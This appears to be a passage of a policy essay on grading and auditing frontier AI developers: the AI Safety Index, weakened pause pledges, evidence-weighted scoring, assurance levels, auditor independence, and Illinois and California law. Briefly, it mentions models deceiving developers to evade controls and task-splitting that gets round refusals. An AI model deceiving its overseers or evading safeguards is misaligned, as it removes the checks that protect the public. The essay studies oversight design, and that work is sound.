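Companies do not always keep the practices that earn them credit, which suggests that good grades do not influence them strongly. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model would help someone carry out a biological attack. By December, the Future of Life Institute was criticising Anthropic's latest risk assessment for lacking such a trial. None of the companies had run one for the flagship models assessed in the 2026 edition.

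Anthropic had also earned credit for not training its models on users' conversations, but it then moved towards doing so by default. Both changes had obvious benefits for the company, because training data is valuable and trials with people are expensive. Anthropic remained in first place throughout, so it had little reason to worry about its closest rivals in the ranking.

A company can also change a standard that it is about to miss. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before the company had to meet that standard. The post presumes that Anthropic couldn't have met the old version, which is a guess about motive. Whatever the motive, a rater who reads only the current document could record the standard as met without noticing the change.

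### Weaker promises to pause

The most important evidence against the Index's influence concerns companies' plans for a model that becomes too dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that safety frameworks commonly include a promise to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready.

In 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

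Some of these companies give competition as their reason. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But no company offered to stop first, and all three would pause only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

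The reviewers replied that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom", because each company can wait for the others. They blamed Anthropic in particular for undermining safety frameworks across the industry. A lone pause might achieve little, but a promise that depends on rivals gives the public no assurance when it would matter most, while those rivals are racing.

The retreat hardly shows in the companies' grades for safety frameworks.

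| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Two of the four companies got a better grade than before. Reviewers liked the detail in Anthropic's new framework and its commitment to outside audits, and they gave Meta credit for describing more clearly how its models could cause harm. These strengths seem to have offset the weaker promises. In the first edition, "conditional pauses" was one of eight indicators for frameworks, but later editions used four broader ones. A minimum standard for pause commitments would have stopped any company that dropped its promise from going up a grade. Readers could still learn about the retreat from the written findings, from which Axios took the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

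### What a better study could show

Every frontier AI company has been graded at least once, so there is no similar ungraded company to compare them with. The Index has very probably led companies to answer its survey, and it may have hastened Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. The weakened promises suggest that the Index has little influence when meeting a request would mean losing a lead over competitors. It may still have had some influence in those cases, since companies might have weakened their promises sooner or further without it.

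The Institute could make its scores easier to compare across editions with little extra work. It publishes the evidence for each edition, so it could ask the current panel to grade the previous edition's evidence again alongside the new evidence. If the panel gave OpenAI's old evidence 2.20 instead of the original 2.31, that would mean the reviewers had become stricter, and OpenAI's latest score of 2.28 would be an improvement.

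Finding a comparison group is harder. The Institute chooses companies partly by how their models rank on a public leaderboard, so researchers could compare companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Johnson did in his study of press releases about fined employers. But Johnson had many workplaces to compare, whereas only a few AI companies would be close to the cutoff, and those below it might have less money to spend on safety.

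An experiment could compare requests instead of companies. Suppose the Institute drew up eight specific requests for each of nine companies and published a random half of the 72. If companies then carried out 30% of the published requests within six months and 10% of the unpublished ones, one edition would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference, and two editions would have about an 85% chance. These figures assume that companies decide on each request separately, but a new head of safety might act on several at once.

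The Institute would have to hold back some good advice for six months, so none of that advice should be urgent. It would also have to choose requests that outsiders can check, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Checking whether staff investigate the reports they receive would require access to the company.

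## What would a verified scoring scheme for AI developers need?

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI lack the access needed to check developers' claims. A rater with that access would still need to decide what to score, how to treat unproven claims, who should do the checking, and what should happen to a developer that does badly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for verification. It proposes audits rather than scores, but a scoring scheme could use most of the same design. Its many authors include people from METR and SaferAI, which already assess developers or their models and might gain work if audits became standard.

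### Documents, processes or incidents?

Documents are the easiest thing to score and let a rater compare every developer on the same terms, but they don't show whether a developer keeps its promises.

Processes are closer to what matters. An auditor can repeat some of the developer's own safety tests to see whether they give the reported results, or take one model release and find out who approved it and on what evidence. This requires confidential records, interviews and care in choosing what to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

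- The auditor examines the flagship model, while a riskier version is in use inside the company.
- The developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software splits the task into many steps.
- The public service is secure, but the place where the company stores the model's weights is not. (These weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, not the weights in a score.) A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

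They conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Incidents are the measure closest to actual harm, but a developer can lower its count by reporting fewer of them, and a higher count may only mean that staff trust the reporting system, as at British Airways. A rater could instead score how quickly a developer reported an incident and whether it fixed the cause.

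The law will supply some of this evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm, so reports should be rare. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. A rater would learn more from near misses, which it would have to get from the developers.

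### Making points depend on evidence

A scoring scheme can discourage empty claims by multiplying the points for each criterion by a number that reflects the quality of the evidence. Suppose a rater multiplies by 0.25 if a developer only claims to meet a criterion, 0.5 if it has documented this, and 1 if an outsider has checked it. A hypothetical developer claims full marks on all three criteria.

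| Criterion | Weight | Evidence | Multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | 40 | Documented | 0.5 | 20 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | Only claimed | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Control over releases | 30 | Externally checked | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **57.5** |

Under the evidence rule, a developer that documents everything but lets nobody check gets at most 50 points, so it can't reach any band that starts above 50. A rater that took the developer's word would give it 100. The developer can also use the rule to work out which check would add the most points. Opening its tests to an auditor could add 22.5, compared with 20 for a check of its security, even though security has a bigger weight.

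The rule has a loophole if developers choose which claims to have checked. Suppose an auditor would find that the tests deserve only a fifth of full marks. The developer would get 30 × 0.2 = 6 points, fewer than the 7.5 it gets for an unchecked claim, so it would do better to avoid the audit. In general, a check raises the score only if the true mark is more than a quarter of the mark claimed without documentation, or more than half of the mark claimed with it. The rater can close the loophole by choosing at random which claims to check.

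Random checks would also help set the multipliers, which are guesses at first. If auditors awarded documented claims two-thirds of the claimed marks on average, the fair multiplier for such claims would be about 0.67.

A harder problem is that the total mixes how good a developer is with how much it has proved. Another developer could let auditors check everything, earn 57.5% on each criterion and get the same total. The same score could therefore describe an excellent but secretive developer or a mediocre but open one. The rater could also publish the points claimed and the points confirmed beside the total. The first developer would have 100 points claimed and 30 confirmed, and the second would have 57.5 confirmed.

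### Which items need floors?

Security against theft is an obvious candidate for a floor, because even good safeguards on a developer's own service don't restrict someone who has stolen the model. Another candidate is whether anyone at the company can stop a release.

A minimum standard for promises to pause would be harder to agree on, because some developers object to pausing when their competitors don't. A rater could avoid that dispute by requiring only that a developer name a person with the power to delay a release, and keep records showing that this person reviewed the evidence for each one.

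A minimum score for each criterion can be harsh when points depend on evidence. If the invented developer needed half the available points on every criterion, it would just pass on security, with 20 out of 40, but fail on tests, with 7.5 out of 30, even if the tests were excellent. That seems acceptable if the developer could have had the tests checked and chose not to, but not if no competent auditor was available.

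### Four levels of assurance

How much a check proves depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
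| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; relevant internal messages; any decision or system | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
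| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that they found no sign in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for that model. At AAL-3, they could use records of computing power to rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for checking compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China.

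In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by mid-year, given some investment. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the earliest, both with a lot of uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

Their rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The Illinois act applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost those developers less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, but it could be prohibitive for a small developer.

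A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's precautions are terrible, so a rater should publish the level beside the score. The rater could also use the level to refine the multipliers, so that a three-week check counts for less than a six-month one.

### Getting at confidential evidence

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. A leaked security plan helps thieves, and auditors who work for several companies could carry trade secrets between them. The cautious option is for auditors to read documents on the company's premises and take nothing away. Illinois allows developers to insist on this and to restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

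Another option is a secure computing environment where auditors can run tests without taking the model away. Ideally it also hides the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

The rater also needs a rule for when a company refuses to share information. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company has no good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. They also say an independent body should settle disputes. This is like giving a hospital zero for not answering a survey, but it is fairer because the auditor hears the company's reason first.

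### Who appoints and pays the checkers?

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire its own auditor. It needs no new institution, and the developer can choose a firm that understands its technology. Illinois and California both accept this arrangement, but neither lets the auditor's payment depend on the result. That stops an obvious bribe, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment is a strong argument for taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company.

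A rater could instead appoint auditors at random and pay them from a shared fund. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, since it will charge large developers a share of what the state spends running the law. Finding enough auditors is difficult, though. If only a handful of firms can assess an advanced model, and some have advised the developer or hope to work for it, there may be no suitable firm to appoint.

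Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules for auditors at higher assurance levels. At AAL-1, auditors only disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also disclose the terms of the contract, avoid relying on one client for their income, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. This requirement seems to start too late, because the leading companies would spend the first few years at AAL-2, where they would still pay their own auditors.

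They also want a body that inspects the auditors, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. Repeating a sample of audits would give that body something to inspect. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit, repeating two of the audits would add $2 million, or $200,000 per developer.

### How often should the criteria change?

AI companies can release several models in a year, so a fixed checklist soon misses new dangers. But frequent changes to the checklist make scores hard to compare over time, as with the AI Safety Index. A rater could keep core criteria fixed for several years and revise the rest annually.

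Evidence also goes out of date, often faster than criteria do. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would check for daily changes in the model's behaviour. An audit finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held.

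A score could work the same way. If the invented developer reorganised its release committee, the check on its release controls would lapse, and the controls would count only as documented until an auditor checked them again. The developer would lose 15 points and fall to 42.5. This prevents the score from relying on an outdated check, but it also penalises a company for reorganising, even if the new committee is better. A grace period of a few months would reduce that problem.

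### What should the public see?

A rater could publish everything, publish a summary, or give the results only to the company and perhaps a regulator. Full publication would expose security weaknesses. Complete secrecy might encourage staff to be candid, as INPO argues for nuclear plants, but AI companies don't yet have INPO's combination of mutual insurance, peer pressure and a strict regulator.

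The middle option is to publish the score for each criterion, the assurance level and any failed floor, and send the details to the board and the regulator. Under Illinois law, a developer has 30 days after receiving its audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the information they protect. Because the developer makes the redactions itself, readers would have more reason to trust the public version if an auditor had to confirm in writing that it was not misleading.

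Companies should also be able to correct factual errors before publication. The rater could publish a list of the changes it made at their request, so that outsiders could see whether companies were negotiating rather than correcting errors.

### What should a bad score trigger?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit research organisation RAND, examined seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such schemes need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, compliance was worse and more security gaps appeared.

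The researchers then compared four approaches for AI developers. The ratings are their own judgements and cover only protection against theft and misuse.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Result of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High | Rising penalties, publicity, suspension of operations |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium | Loss of approval |
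| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Loss of certificate, publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | None beyond market reactions |

Government enforcement would cover every high-risk developer, including those that would never volunteer. It would also place a heavier burden on developers, which Mitch and colleagues think could hold back innovation. An industry scheme can draw on engineers who know the technology, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But demanding standards would drive members away from an industry scheme.

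The industry and federal-approval options could work together. Regulators' acceptance helped IOSA grow, and large customers' demands did the same for Canada's safety certificates. A government would similarly strengthen a private score if it bought AI only from developers above a certain band. Brundage and colleagues also want government buyers to require audits, especially for health and defence.

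Consequences should also match the fault. A missing document might lead to a deadline and a second visit, while a failure to meet the minimum security standard might delay the next release until the developer had fixed the problem. If any bad result could lead to a shutdown, auditors and officials would be reluctant to record bad results.

### What exists in late 2026

The Illinois act comes closest to compulsory verification. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year, with access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI requires such audits.

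Under the act, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't assign points or bands. The developer writes its own safety framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including danger thresholds and security, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass.

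A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, depending on how serious the violation is. This gives it a reason to keep its promises, but also to make vaguer ones. A score for the content of the framework, like SaferAI's, would encourage more specific promises. The fines are also small, since even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a large developer's revenue.

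California approved two laws in September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law doesn't require developers to use them and contains no score. Each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so results from two designated auditors could be impossible to compare. Developers may still want an audit, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from a model, although it doesn't settle the case. The other law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive, so it concerns the quality of auditors rather than grades for developers.

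A federal executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced AI systems. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the framework was still confidential. While it remains confidential, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or whether they grade the results.

Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to have outside evaluators embedded in their companies. These evaluators could supply the checked evidence that today's scores lack. The pledge's value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine, publish without permission, and stay if the company dislikes their findings.

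### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues, partly from incident statistics and case histories, that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in both industries, and that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could play a similar role. These bodies plausibly helped, but neither IOSA's accident figures in aviation nor INPO's record in nuclear power proves it. AI also differs from aviation in ways that make scoring harder.

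IOSA covers about 450 airlines, while the latest AI Safety Index grades nine developers. With so few, it is hard to show that scores predict serious incidents. If two of the nine had serious incidents, both would be in the bottom three by luck alone about one time in twelve. But a small industry is cheaper to check thoroughly. Nine AAL-2 audits might cost around $9 million a year, at the low end of the estimate. INPO also shows that a small group of chief executives can put a lot of pressure on one another, although AI developers compete much more directly than most nuclear operators did in INPO's early years.

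An airline's IOSA registration lasts two years, and an AI developer may replace all its models in that time. Much of what IOSA checks is about management, though, and a company's reporting lines or its procedure for approving releases need not change with each model. Those can be audited on a schedule, while releases trigger separate reviews. A developer could still train and use a powerful model internally before any reviewer knows about it, which is why the higher assurance levels track computing power.

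AI has no agreed standard comparable to the international rules behind much of IOSA. But airlines had no consistent audit standard of their own before 2003, so building a scheme can lead to agreement. Auditors can also start by checking whether a developer keeps its own commitments, which doesn't require agreement on what every developer should do. This check alone would favour companies that promise little, so it is only a first step. California's agency must convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards, and a rater could build on the results.

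The most serious difference from aviation is that AI developers have no accident rate to check scores against, so nobody can tell whether a developer with 80 points is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as one with 40. Aviation only partly solves this problem, because fatal crashes are too rare to test the scores of individual airlines. Raters of AI developers could test more modest predictions, such as whether high-scoring developers have fewer security breaches, or whether outside testers find fewer dangerous abilities that they had missed. If these predictions held, that would show that the score tracks carefulness, but not that this kind of carefulness prevents an unprecedented disaster.

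Even the modest test requires incident records that name the developer. From 2029, Illinois will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but only in anonymous, aggregated form. The state would have to compare incidents with scores itself, or let researchers do so in confidence.
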